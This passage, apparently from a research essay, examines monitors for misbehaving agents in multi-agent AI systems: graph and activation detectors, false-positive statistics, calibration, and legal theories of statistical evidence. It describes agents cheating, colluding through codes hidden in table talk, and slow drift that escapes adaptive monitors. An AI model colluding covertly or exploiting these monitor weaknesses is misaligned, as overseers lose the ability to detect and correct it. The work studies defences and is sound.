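| SentinelAgent | Two case studies | One attack at a time | Two different systems | No rate given |
| INFA-Guard | Not stated for the main tests, also 20 and 50 | Not stated | Four graph shapes; two models | No rate given |

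GUARDIAN's figures are false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong, so its precision was between 69% and 92%. A correct removal did not always mean that the agent had done anything wrong, because some tests had no attacker and the task was to find agents that had stated something false by mistake. Zhou, Wang and Yang argue that a wrong removal does little damage because the remaining agents can usually do the same work. This is reasonable for interchangeable agents answering a quiz, but an audit agent may have no substitute.

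In a test with a memory attack, SAIGuard detected harmful messages with 98.4% precision and 99.0% recall. If three in eight messages in that test were harmful, its false-positive rate was about 1%.

Many of the papers instead emphasise the attack success rate, usually the share of agents that end up giving a wrong or harmful answer. On tool attacks, this rate was 67.5% without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. Shi and colleagues averaged the rate over four kinds of attack and found 34.6% without a defence, 17.4% with G-Safeguard, 16.5% with XG-Guard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. These are large improvements in safety, but a detector can achieve them while also isolating innocent agents, so the attack success rate cannot replace a false-positive rate.

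Tests on groups of new sizes are mostly encouraging. Zhou, Lu and colleagues used INFA-Guard on larger groups without retraining it, and the attack success rate after three rounds fell from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. GUARDIAN did less well as groups grew. On mathematics problems without attackers, the group's accuracy dropped from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while a simpler version that ignored earlier rounds stayed above 49%. Zhou, Wang and Yang trained a separate GUARDIAN model for each set of questions, so their results don't show how it would do on a new kind of task.

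The innocent agents in such tests are probably too much alike. Zhou, Wang and Yang gave all the agents on a task the same role, and Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Go Rogue* that agents in this kind of round-by-round test typically share one set of instructions. If every innocent agent answers the same question in the same role, being different is good evidence of being an attacker. The test doesn't show how often the detector would flag a harmless agent with a rare job.

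### An honest agent among cheaters

Detectors make opposite assumptions about what an agent's neighbours reveal about it. TAM treats an agent as suspicious if it differs from its neighbours, and XG-Guard compares the agent with the whole discussion. INFA-Guard treats an agent as more suspicious if its neighbours are bad. To see how each assumption works on its own, suppose one rule scores only an agent's difference from its neighbours and another scores only its closeness to cheaters.

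| The agent | Its neighbours | Score for being different | Score for being close to cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest | Are honest | Low | Low |
| Cheats | Are honest | High | Low |
| Cheats | Cheat | Low | High |
| Is honest | Cheat | High | High |

Each rule catches one kind of cheater and misses the other. Only the honest agent among cheaters scores high on both. If a monitor required high scores on both rules to reduce false positives, it would flag only that honest agent in these four cases.

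The first rule works only while the cheaters are a minority. Give each of eight agents a 1 if it cheats and a 0 if it does not, and score it by its distance from the group's average, a much simplified version of XG-Guard's score:

| Cheaters among eight agents | Score of each cheater | Score of each honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

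With five cheaters and three honest agents, a monitor that flags the three highest scores would flag all the honest agents. Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that most agents in a discussion are benign, which is often true when an outsider attacks a few of them. That assumption can fail when a bad habit spreads or when all the agents have the same faulty task. For example, among Vaid's luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat, one that reported the faulty test would have been the anomaly.

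GUARDIAN also looks for departures from the pattern, but it does not always remove the dissenter. Zhou, Wang and Yang give an example in which four agents had to find the centre of a cube from three of its corners. Only one was right. Two others shared a wrong answer, and the fourth had a different wrong answer. GUARDIAN removed the fourth agent, and one of the two that had shared an answer then adopted the correct solution. GUARDIAN may have kept the correct agent because its reasoning resembled the others' more than its answer did. This is a single example that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often GUARDIAN keeps a lone correct agent.

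The second assumption appears openly in the work of Zhou, Lu and colleagues, who call it a "guilt-by-association" principle. They prove that an agent with an attacker or an infected agent for a neighbour is at least as likely to be infected as an average agent. The proof assumes that infection can only come from a neighbour. Every infected agent then has a bad neighbour, which gives

P(infected, given a bad neighbour) = P(infected) / P(bad neighbour)

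Suppose 20% of agents are infected and every infected agent has a bad neighbour. If 25% of all agents have a bad neighbour, an agent with one has an 80% chance of being infected. If 95% do, the chance is only 21%, barely above the 20% for an agent picked at random. In a small, closely linked group with three attackers, nearly every agent is likely to have a bad neighbour, so the principle is true but not very informative.

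The proof also has a gap, because Zhou, Lu and colleagues define an infected agent as any non-attacker that answers correctly at first and incorrectly later. An agent can meet this definition by making its own mistake, even if it has no bad neighbours.

INFA-Guard applies the principle in two places. During training, it adds a penalty for calling an agent infected when none of its neighbours looks bad:

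penalty = *p*(1 − *a*)²(1 − *b*)²

Here *p* is the agent's estimated probability of being infected, *a* is the highest attacker probability among its neighbours, and *b* is the highest infection probability among them. Suppose the detector wrongly puts *p* at 0.8 for an honest agent. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If *a* rises to 0.9 because one neighbour is probably an attacker, the penalty falls to about 0.006. The training also penalises wrong labels directly, but the extra protection this penalty gives against false accusations almost disappears for an honest agent with bad neighbours.

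After the network makes its predictions, a set of rules corrects them. An agent marked as infected keeps the mark if any neighbour also has one. If none does, the detector can drop the mark, as long as the agent is more than two steps from any supposed attacker and its probability of infection isn't rising. So if the detector wrongly marks two honest agents, it may clear one and not the other only because of their neighbours.

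If an isolated agent's mark does not meet the conditions for removal, INFA-Guard also flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour, on the assumption that the source was missed. It does the same when an unmarked agent's probability of infection rises quickly. The published rule sets no minimum score for the neighbour, so one false alarm can lead directly to a second.

The responses can also silence a dissenter without removing it. INFA-Guard has a language model rewrite an infected agent's reply, with instructions to consider the other agents' replies that include a warning that some of those agents may be attackers or infected. If most of them give the same wrong answer, the model could still change a correct reply to match. SAIGuard would leave the agent in place, but it might block or rewrite the agent's report of the cheating if the normal runs it learned from contained no such reports.

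A direct test would put one honest agent among several cheaters and count how often the detector flags the honest one. None of the tests in the tables reports that figure. A natural choice for the honest agent would be one that reported cheating teammates in Ozer and colleagues' experiments, since its messages differ from its teammates' and it has had contact with a known cheater.

### Detectors that read activations instead of the graph

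Some researchers detect misbehaving agents without the graph, using a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. Xu and colleagues built one such detector, AcMAS, because they think graph-based detectors make two assumptions that often fail. The first is that a harmful message looks harmful, but an attacker can spread a bad instruction over many innocent-looking steps. The second is that agents work in rounds, but in many systems each agent starts when its own task is ready, so some messages arrive late and the graph no longer resembles those in the training data.

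AcMAS averages the activations from normal runs to get a typical pattern, *μ*. It then takes an agent's activations, *h*, at the end of its response and calculates

score = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

If the two patterns point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the score is 0. When the score exceeds a threshold, AcMAS shifts the agent's activations towards the normal pattern instead of isolating the agent.

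Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high. When agents worked in rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94, compared with 0.72 for graph-based detectors. When agents worked at their own pace, AcMAS scored 0.93 and graph-based detectors scored 0.38. The tests covered groups of 8 to 80 agents, with attacks on up to 40% of the agents. Groups completed 97% of their tasks with AcMAS and 83% with detectors that isolate agents.

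AcMAS is still an anomaly detector, so a harmless agent with unusual activations could set it off. The agents that worked at their own pace had different roles, such as coordinator, worker and reviewer, which is some evidence that ordinary differences between jobs do not cause it to misclassify agents. It also avoids both assumptions about neighbours, because it compares an honest dissenter with normal runs rather than with the cheaters around it. But the dissenter reads the cheaters' messages, and Xu and colleagues observe that a malicious message can shift the recipient's activations. Reading those messages may therefore raise the dissenter's score even if it refuses to take part.

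When agents work in rounds, AcMAS can also update the pattern it treats as normal. The new pattern is 70% the old one and 30% the average of the agents it did not flag in the last round. If every unflagged agent cheated in the same way, the pattern would move about two-thirds of the way towards cheating in three rounds. An honest agent could then look increasingly abnormal without having changed. When agents work at their own pace, AcMAS keeps the pattern fixed, which avoids this problem but prevents it from adapting.

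Another reason to use activations, according to researchers at Oxford, is that colluding agents may communicate in code. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes their test, a game of blackjack in which one agent counts cards and tells a teammate when to raise its bets. The signals are hidden in ordinary table talk, using a code that the two agents invent before each game. Every message could come from an honest player, so neither the words nor the graph's edges reveal the collusion.

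The Oxford researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of colluding and honest agents. They then combine the results across the group, for instance by checking whether a few agents differ from the rest. Unlike AcMAS, the probes learn from examples of misconduct, so they can in principle distinguish it from harmless but unusual behavior. For each of four model families, the best method achieved an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games, despite being trained on a very different kind of interaction. It was less reliable on other scenarios.

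For comparison, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to read the table talk and look for suspicious behaviour. It marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones. Monitors that rely on a language model's judgement, such as SentinelAgent, may therefore need specific instructions about what counts as misconduct.

A probe can succeed on blackjack without measuring collusion. The colluding players had to invent and use a secret code, and a probe might respond to the code, the instruction to cooperate, or the cheating itself. The detector that Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt had this weakness. A fair test would include honest players that use a private code, and players that receive the instruction to cheat but ignore it.

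Activations are also available only to a model's developer and to operators that run a model with public weights. An operator that rents a commercial model over the internet usually has only the messages and the graph.

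## False positives at scale and in clusters

Researchers usually test these detectors on a handful of agents, many of them attackers, often three in eight. At a large operator, only one agent in a thousand may be misbehaving. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 agents, 100 of them misbehave, and its detector has a recall of 95%. The table shows how many agents the detector would flag at two false-positive rates.

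| | False-positive rate of 2% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving agents flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Innocent agents flagged | 1,998 | About 100 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 49% |

At the 2% false positive rate, about 95% of the detector's flags are wrong. In a test with three attackers among eight agents, about 3% of its flags would be wrong.

Reaching the 0.1% rate without losing recall takes a better detector, not just a higher threshold.

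### What the AUC leaves out

The two detectors in the table have similar AUCs, about 96.5% and 97.5%, but their precisions are 4.5% and 49%. The AUC figures assume that each detector only flags or doesn't flag, and that ties count as half a win.

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates of 30% or 60%, which would overwhelm this operator with false flags. For half of the flags to be right, theрate has to stay below 0.1%, so only that part of the curve matters here.

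Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that a monitor can rank cases well but flag them poorly. The monitors read the activations of an agent whose tools had returned text containing malicious instructions, and the agent attempted each case ten times. One monitor had an AUC of 92%, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Two other monitors had thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao considers the sample too small, having set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance.

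A low false-positive rate per check can also become a high rate per agent. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Suppose an operator checks 100,000 agents daily with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags about 100 innocent agents on the first day and, if errors on different days are independent, about 2,950 different innocent agents within 30 days. If the same harmless habits trigger the detector every day, the total stays near 100, but those agents are flagged repeatedly.

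A strict limit on false alarms can prevent a detector from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that warn when an agent's run is likely to fail. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on up to 10% of successful runs, the monitors raised no alerts in 25 of 48 experiments. In those experiments, they sorted runs into a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the highest level that alerting on that level alone would have exceeded the limit. In the clearest success, a monitor caught 84% of failures on one set of tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

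### One wrong seed

If a monitor uses flagged agents as seeds, each false flag can produce more. Vaid arranged half of the 256-agent networks as triangular lattices, in which every agent has six neighbours, many of them linked to one another. Suppose that every agent in such a network is innocent and the monitor wrongly takes one as a seed.

The monitor uses the numbers from the earlier example, a starting probability of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 4 for each misbehaving neighbour. It flags any agent with at least one such neighbour. The seed's six neighbours rise to 17%, so the monitor flags them. It then makes the mistake of treating these six as proven culprits and computes all the scores again:

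| Agents | Number | Neighbours now treated as culprits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed's neighbours | 6 | 3 | 77% |
| Agents two steps away, linked to two of the seed's neighbours | 6 | 2 | 46% |
| Agents two steps away, linked to one of the seed's neighbours | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| The seed | 1 | 6 | 99.5% |

Eighteen more innocent agents are now under suspicion, and a third round would bring the number to 36. The scores of the seed's neighbours have risen from 17% to 77% without any new evidence. Even if an investigator clears the seed of the original charge, its six flagged neighbours still give it a score of 99.5%.

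Belief propagation would do less damage, because a suspected agent passes on much weaker evidence than a known culprit. The monitor could also record which seed led to each flag, and withdraw all 18 flags when it clears the seed.

In Vaid's other networks, which had random links, an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to each other. A wrong seed there could reach up to 36 agents within two steps, but each of its neighbours would usually be linked to only one supposed culprit and so would stay at 17%. Clustering limits how far the error spreads but raises the monitor's confidence in it.

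With 100,000 agents, the detector with a 2% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 1,998 as seeds. If each had six neighbours, spreading suspicion one step through the graph could implicate nearly 12,000 more agents.

### Why many flags may be little evidence

Errors also cluster when no seed is involved. Agents on one team may share a tool, a set of instructions and a writing style, so a detector that misjudges one of them can misjudge them all for the same reason. Detectors that average an agent's messages with its neighbours' make the agents look even more alike.

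Suppose a detector flags all 20 members of a team. One team in 1,000 colludes, and the detector flags every member of a colluding team 95% of the time. But 1% of honest teams have installed a software update that also makes the detector flag every member. The likelihood ratio of the 20 flags together is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. With 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, a single flag has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, so all 20 flags raise the odds of collusion only twice as much as one flag would. The probability that the team colludes is about 9%. A monitor that multiplied 20 separate ratios of 47.5 would be practically certain that the team colludes.

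Biologists have the same problem when they test thousands of genes or molecules at once. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the group labels in real datasets, so that any difference they found between groups was false, and applied a standard correction for multiple tests. With measurements of chemical marks on DNA, more than 95% of the shuffled datasets gave no findings, as intended. In the others, up to about 20% of all the sites tested could appear significant. When they tested around 65 small molecules, whose levels are more strongly correlated, about 85% of the molecules sometimes appeared significant.

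Kanduri and colleagues warn that even hundreds of findings can all be false. In one dataset of gene activity with many false findings, the genes in those findings were highly correlated, so a chance fluctuation in one would tend to affect the rest.

### Unrelated traits that follow the same network

Clustering can make two unrelated traits look connected. Suppose a software library spreads among agents through shared files, while a harmless phrase that triggers the detector spreads through their messages. Each ends up common in some regions of the graph and rare in others. If those regions happen to overlap, the detector will flag agents with the library more often, and the operator may conclude that the library causes misconduct. An ordinary statistical test would probably support this conclusion, because it treats thousands of agents as independent evidence when there may be only a few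 independent regions.

Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, simulated this. They gave every member of a network two traits that had no effect on each other, let each trait spread along the links, and tested whether the two were associated. The test should have found an association in about 5% of datasets by chance. They simulated 500 datasets for each setting:

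| How strongly both traits followed the network | Datasets with a false association |
|---|---|
| One trait shuffled, so that it no longer followed the network | 5.2% |
| Weakly | 11.4% |
| Moderately | 20.8% |
| Strongly | 29.0% |

Confounding tends to produce the same association in every network, as when impossible tasks make agents both install the library and cheat. When two unrelated traits merely follow the same links, the library may go with more flags in one network and fewer in the next, and the association averages zero over many separate networks. An operator with several deployments that don't communicate can therefore check whether the association recurs in the same direction. If it does, chance overlap is a poor explanation, but confounding is still possible.

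Lee and Ogburn also simulated confounding, using the network of the Framingham Heart Study, the source of the data on obesity among friends. They generated an artificial trait that was more common among well-connected people, then compared it with participants' real data, such as blood pressure. The estimated associations were no longer centred on zero. Adjusting for the number of connections corrected this, but the confidence intervals could still be too narrow.

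Correcting for network dependence is harder than detecting it. Dong, Zigler and Lee (2025), in *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables*, tested two correction methods on simulated networks of 500 people. One, pre-whitening, estimates how the links make people's values vary together and transforms the values to remove this pattern. The version they tested suits traits that have spread for a single round. The other, the network autocorrelation model, includes neighbours' values in the regression and assumes that the trait spread until the values settled. They ran each analysis at three strengths of dependence, and the table gives the lowest and highest share of datasets in which each analysis found a false association.

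| How the traits spread | No correction | Pre-whitening | Network autocorrelation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one round | 19–22% | 3–6% | 17–19% |
| Until they settled | 30–88% | 7–68% | About 6% |

Each correction works when its assumption about the spread is right and can fail badly when it is wrong. An analyst has some basis for choosing between the corrections if the operator logs when agents read one another's work, but has to guess with only a single snapshot of the graph.

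### Remedies and what they guarantee

Four methods can limit false positives, but they protect different parties.

| Method | What it limits | Whom the guarantee covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the flags | The chance of mistaking random flags for a cluster | The network as a whole | Without a network effect, any agent could equally have had any flag |
| False discovery rate control | The average share of flags that are wrong | The operator, over many batches of flags | Valid p-values and, for the usual version, independence or certain kinds of positive dependence |
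| Conformal thresholds | The false-positive rate | An innocent agent like those used to set the threshold | The new agent is exchangeable with them |
| Control charts | False alarms at each check | The operator of the whole system | Normal behaviour is stable, at least over the reference period |

Shuffling tests whether flags are more clustered than chance would produce. The analyst keeps the graph fixed, randomly reassigns the flags among the agents many times, and compares the real arrangement with the shuffled ones. Lee and Ogburn recommend this test with Moran's *I*, a measure of how similar linked agents are. *I* is the average of (*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)(*yⱼ* − *ȳ*) over all linked pairs, divided by the variance of *y*. *yᵢ* could be 1 if the monitor flagged agent *i* and 0 if not, which makes *ȳ* the share of agents flagged.

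A simpler measure is the number of edges that join two flagged agents. If 100,000 agents have six neighbours each, there are 300,000 edges. If the 2,093 flags in the first example were spread at random, about 131 of those edges would join two flagged agents. If the actual number were 600, the flags would almost certainly be clustered, but either a conspiracy or a faulty update could be the cause.

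If agents running one model get more flags and mostly work together, a permutation test will find a cluster unless the analyst shuffles flags only among agents with the same model. A detector that passes suspicion along edges produces clusters by design, so a fair comparison requires shuffling which agents are seeds and rerunning the whole detector each time.

### Limiting the share of false flags

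The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It needs a p-value for each agent, the probability that an innocent agent would score at least as high. The monitor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

*p₍ᵢ₎* ≤ *qi* / *m*

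It then flags the *i* agents with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most *q*. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* that this bound also holds for certain kinds of positive dependence, in which innocent agents' scores tend to rise together.

The guarantee holds only on average over batches. With *q* at 5%, a monitor could raise no false flags for 19 weeks and then, in the twentieth, flag only innocent agents, perhaps hundreds of them. The average weekly share of wrong flags would still be 5%. Kanduri and colleagues used this procedure on their shuffled data, and their results followed the same pattern. The guarantee limits the operator's wasted effort in the long run but does little to protect innocent agents in a bad week.

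The Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any dependence between the tests. It divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 12 for 100,000 agents, so it misses more culprits. When Kanduri and colleagues added real differences to some of their simulated data, this version produced fewer and smaller bursts of false findings than Benjamini–Hochberg but also found fewer of the real differences. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding, was among the methods with the fewest false findings and the fewest real ones.

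Zheng and colleagues try to control the share of flags that are wrong in the batch at hand. They prove they can do this, however the scores depend on one another, if the analyst knows how the innocent agents' scores in that batch are distributed. A faulty update that raised many innocent scores would show up in this distribution, and the threshold would rise to match. In practice the analyst has to estimate the distribution, and the guarantee holds only approximately, for large numbers of tests. The method needs at least three scores for each agent and assumes they are independent given whether the agent is guilty. Scores that all react to the same harmless update would fit this assumption poorly.

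### Thresholds set from innocent agents

Conformal methods obtain p-values by comparing a new agent with *n* agents that the operator has already found to be innocent, called the calibration set:

*p* = (1 + the number of calibration agents that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If the new agent is innocent and exchangeable with the calibration agents, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely, the chance that *p* is 5% or less is at most 5%. This holds for any detector because, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the same limit on false positives but catch hardly any culprits.

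Very low false-positive rates need large calibration sets, because with *n* calibration agents, *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). Suppose the operator of 100,000 agents wants to flag about 100 of them using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with *q* at 5%. The flagged agents' p-values would have to be 0.00005 or less, which requires at least 19,999 calibration agents.

All the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If its scores are unusually low, every new agent looks more suspicious than it should. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) identifies this dependence as the main difficulty in controlling the false discovery rate with conformal p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls this rate, but only on average over the calibration sets the operator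 might have drawn. It also develops stricter p-values whose guarantee applies to the calibration set the operator actually has.

Gao gives a formula for the smallest calibration set that can certify a threshold. To be confident at level 1 − *δ* that the false-positive rate is at most *α*, the operator needs at least

*m* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

innocent cases. For 95% confidence in a rate of 5%, this is 59. For a rate of 0.1% it is 2,995. The cases have to be independent, so 20 members of one team may count for little more than one. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent cases were available, too few to certify even a 10% rate, and the monitor had to abstain.

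A limit on the average false-positive rate also doesn't protect every group. A rate of 2% can mean that 2% of the innocent agents in each team are flagged, or that every innocent agent in one team out of 50 is flagged. An operator can calibrate each group separately. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks messages between agents managing an energy system, does this for six kinds of claim and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. An operator could also compare an audit agent only with earlier audit agents, but if there are only 19 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 5%.

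*CRC-SGAD* (Bai, Zheng and Zeng, 2025) adapts conformal methods to graph anomaly detectors. It limits both the false-positive rate and the share of anomalies missed, and allows the detector to leave a case undecided. With both limits at 10%, one detector gave a definite answer for 90% of the nodes in an Amazon dataset and 58% in a Yelp dataset. The method needs labelled examples of normal and anomalous nodes, divided at random between calibration and testing. An operator that calibrates on its existing teams and then adds a team with a different job breaks the method's assumption that the new agents are exchangeable with the old ones.

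### Control charts for changing populations

Agents also change as they learn from one another, so a threshold set in January may be wrong by June. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted a method that factories use to watch for faults. At each check, the monitor reduces the answers of all the agents to a single number and raises an alarm if it falls outside

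mean ± *k* × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from earlier checks. With *k* = 3 and normally distributed values, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.27% per check, so a monitor that checks every hour would raise one about every 15 days.

Helm and colleagues tested this on five agents that answered questions and learned from one another's replies. The correct answers to some questions changed over time. The chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned when its limits were fixed during an early period. When the limits were recalculated from the previous 200 checks, it raised few false alarms and still caught an agent that suddenly began giving malicious answers.

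Adaptive limits, like the updated pattern in AcMAS, can shift to include misbehaviour that grows gradually. In a simulation of 100,000 agents that used simple programs in place of language models, 100 malicious agents planted a false answer in the memories of 57% of the others, but the chart raised no more alarms than it did without the attack. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift.

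An alarm from such a chart applies to the whole system and doesn't identify any agent, so it cannot wrongly flag an innocent one. An operator could keep a separate chart for each agent, but with 99,900 innocent agents and a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, about 270 of them would be flagged at every check.

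## What a flag from the graph can justify

Better data can make a flag more accurate, but the operator still has to decide what to do about the flagged agent. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether a high probability of guilt is enough to justify acting against a person.

### The prison yard and the gatecrashers

Two thought experiments have shaped the set of puzzles about statistics in court that Ross describes in *Recent work on the proof paradox*. The legal scholar Charles Nesson published the first in 1979. In Ross's version, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The hundredth knew nothing of the plan and took no part, but no evidence shows which prisoner that was. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on this basis.

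The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the second, about gatecrashers, in 1977. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which 1,000 people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was in the crowd. The probability that he didn't pay is 99%, and a civil claim normally needs only just over 50%, but few people would hold him liable.

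Courts have faced similar cases. In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver into a parked car and did not stop. Only one company ran a bus line on that street, so the bus probably belonged to it. The state's highest court held that "mathematical chances" were not enough, as Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* Harvard Wiki's *Prison Yard (1979)* quotes Nesson, who wondered why a court would throw out a highly probable case of this kind but let a jury hear a less probable one that included testimony.

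In a version for agents, 100 agents have access to a customer database, and 99 of them copy it to an outside server within a minute. The log shows 99 copies, but the senders' names have been lost. The operator knows exactly what it suspects each agent of doing, whereas a flag based on an agent's neighbours often doesn't specify an act. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that the thought experiments start with a defendant and an underspecified act, whereas real courts start with a specific accusation. An operator that can't name the act doesn't know what to look for in the agent's log.

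### A causal link to the act

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a cab that forces a driver off the road at night. Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs in town, so there is a 60% probability that the cab was one of its own. Thomson suggests that the case lacks evidence with a suitable causal connection to the accident. For example, a witness might say that the cab looked red, and the cab's being red would explain that report. Red Cab might have given its drivers a drunken party that evening, which would help to explain the accident. Or a red cab whose driver seemed drunk might have hit a parked car four blocks further on, and the driver's drinking would explain both crashes. The company's share of the cabs neither explains the accident nor is explained by it.

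Thomson wants such a link so that a verdict is not right only by luck. Suppose Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. One pellet kills the man, and nobody can tell whose it was. A jury that convicted Tice of murder would have a 95% chance of being right, but nothing in its evidence would guarantee that Tice fired the fatal pellet. Thomson thinks it unjust to impose a penalty on that basis.

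Under this account, some evidence from an interaction graph would count. If an agent read a neighbour's cheat before its own suspected cheat, the neighbour's cheat could help to explain the agent's, much like the party. If both agents used a faulty tool, the tool could explain both cheats, much like the driver's drinking. But the bare fact that 58% of the agents on a message board joined an attack is like Red Cab's share of the cabs. Thomson also accepts that evidence with a causal link can be weaker than a statistic, so an operator could have causal evidence against an agent that is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

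Smith objects that a causal link is sometimes missing even when a court is right to rely on the evidence. A witness may have lied about the cab's colour, in which case the colour had no effect on the testimony. If nothing casts doubt on the witness, a court can still reasonably find against Red Cab. Thomson could answer that the jury only has to be sure enough that its evidence contains a guarantee. But the verdict then depends on a probability again, and a critic can ask why a probable guarantee is any better than a high probability that the cab was red.

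### Whether an innocent agent would also have been flagged

Enoch and colleagues ask what would have happened if the accused had been innocent. They call a belief sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose a bus causes an accident, and the evidence against the Blue Bus Company is either that it runs 70% of the buses in the area or that a witness who is right 70% of the time identified a Blue Bus. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said something different, but Blue Bus's market share would have been the same.

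A flag that relies only on an agent's neighbours is usually insensitive, meaning that the monitor would have flagged the agent even if it had been honest. The neighbours would still have cheated, unless the agent had influenced them.

Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They imagine choosing between two court systems for one's children, one that convicts only with knowledge of guilt and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second. Their later paper *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* discusses the opposite preference as "knowledge-fetishism".

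Their reason for distrusting statistics is deterrence, an argument they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. If 98% of a crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that basis, a court will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket. He may as well not buy one. For an agent with given neighbours, the strength of the deterrent is

P(flag, if it misbehaves) − P(flag, if it behaves)

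If a monitor flags every agent with a cheating neighbour, an agent with such a neighbour has a 100% chance of being flagged whether or not it cheats itself. If the monitor instead reads the agent's own code, catching 95% of cheats and wrongly flagging 1% of honest agents, cheating raises the agent's chance of being flagged by 94 percentage points.

This argument applies to some agents but not all. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, one model complied much more after hearing that a peer had been fined, while many models barely reacted to news that a peer had escaped an audit. The argument applies more clearly to the companies that build agents. If an operator bans a developer's agent because of its neighbours, the developer cannot prevent the next ban by making the agent more honest. An operator that trains its agents on such flags could also teach them not to report culprits,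 because a report can create an edge that raises the reporter's score.

Smith argues that sensitivity doesn't separate good evidence from bad. A lying witness would have named Blue Bus whatever had happened, so the testimony isn't sensitive, but a court with no reason to suspect the lie can still rely on it. In another example, 100 people, including Joe, carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one paid. If Joe stole his on impulse and would otherwise have left without a television, the evidence against him is sensitive, because it would not exist if he were innocent. It still seems wrong to convict him only because 99 of the 100 stole. A court also can't find out whether its evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

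In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend a clarified version of their account against such counterexamples. The deterrence formula avoids Smith's last difficulty because an operator can estimate both probabilities from groups of agents without first deciding whether a particular agent is guilty.

### Mistakes that need an explanation

Smith proposes a different requirement, normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If an eyewitness says that Joe stole a television and he did not, there must be some explanation, such as that the witness lied or mistook someone else for him. If the only evidence is that 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen, Joe may be the person who paid, and that would need no further explanation.

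By this test, a payment signed with an agent's key supports the claim that the agent made the payment. If the agent did not make it, someone must have stolen the key, altered the log or made some other error. A cheating neighbour does not support the claim that the agent cheated, because agents with cheating neighbours often stay honest. Even a very high anomaly score may fail the test. If a detector gives scores that high to one innocent agent in 20,000, an operator with 100,000 innocent agents should expect about five such scores even when nothing has gone wrong.

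DNA evidence is the hardest case for Smith. Police sometimes identify a suspect only by running a crime-scene sample through a database. An innocent person could match by coincidence, so Smith's standard would rule out a conviction based on the match alone, however rare the profile. Some courts have nevertheless convicted people on little else. Smith leaves open whether this conflict counts against the convictions or against the standard, and admits that he has not shown why the law should care about normic support.

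Probability can explain some of the reluctance to convict in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* points out that a database match can have a high likelihood ratio and still leave a lower probability of guilt than a match backed by other evidence. In Thomson's example, a witness saw that the killer had four unusual features, which only one man in ten million has together. If there are a billion men, 100 of them have all four features, so a man who has them but whom nothing else connects to the crime has a 1% chance of being the killer.

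### If only probability and costs matter

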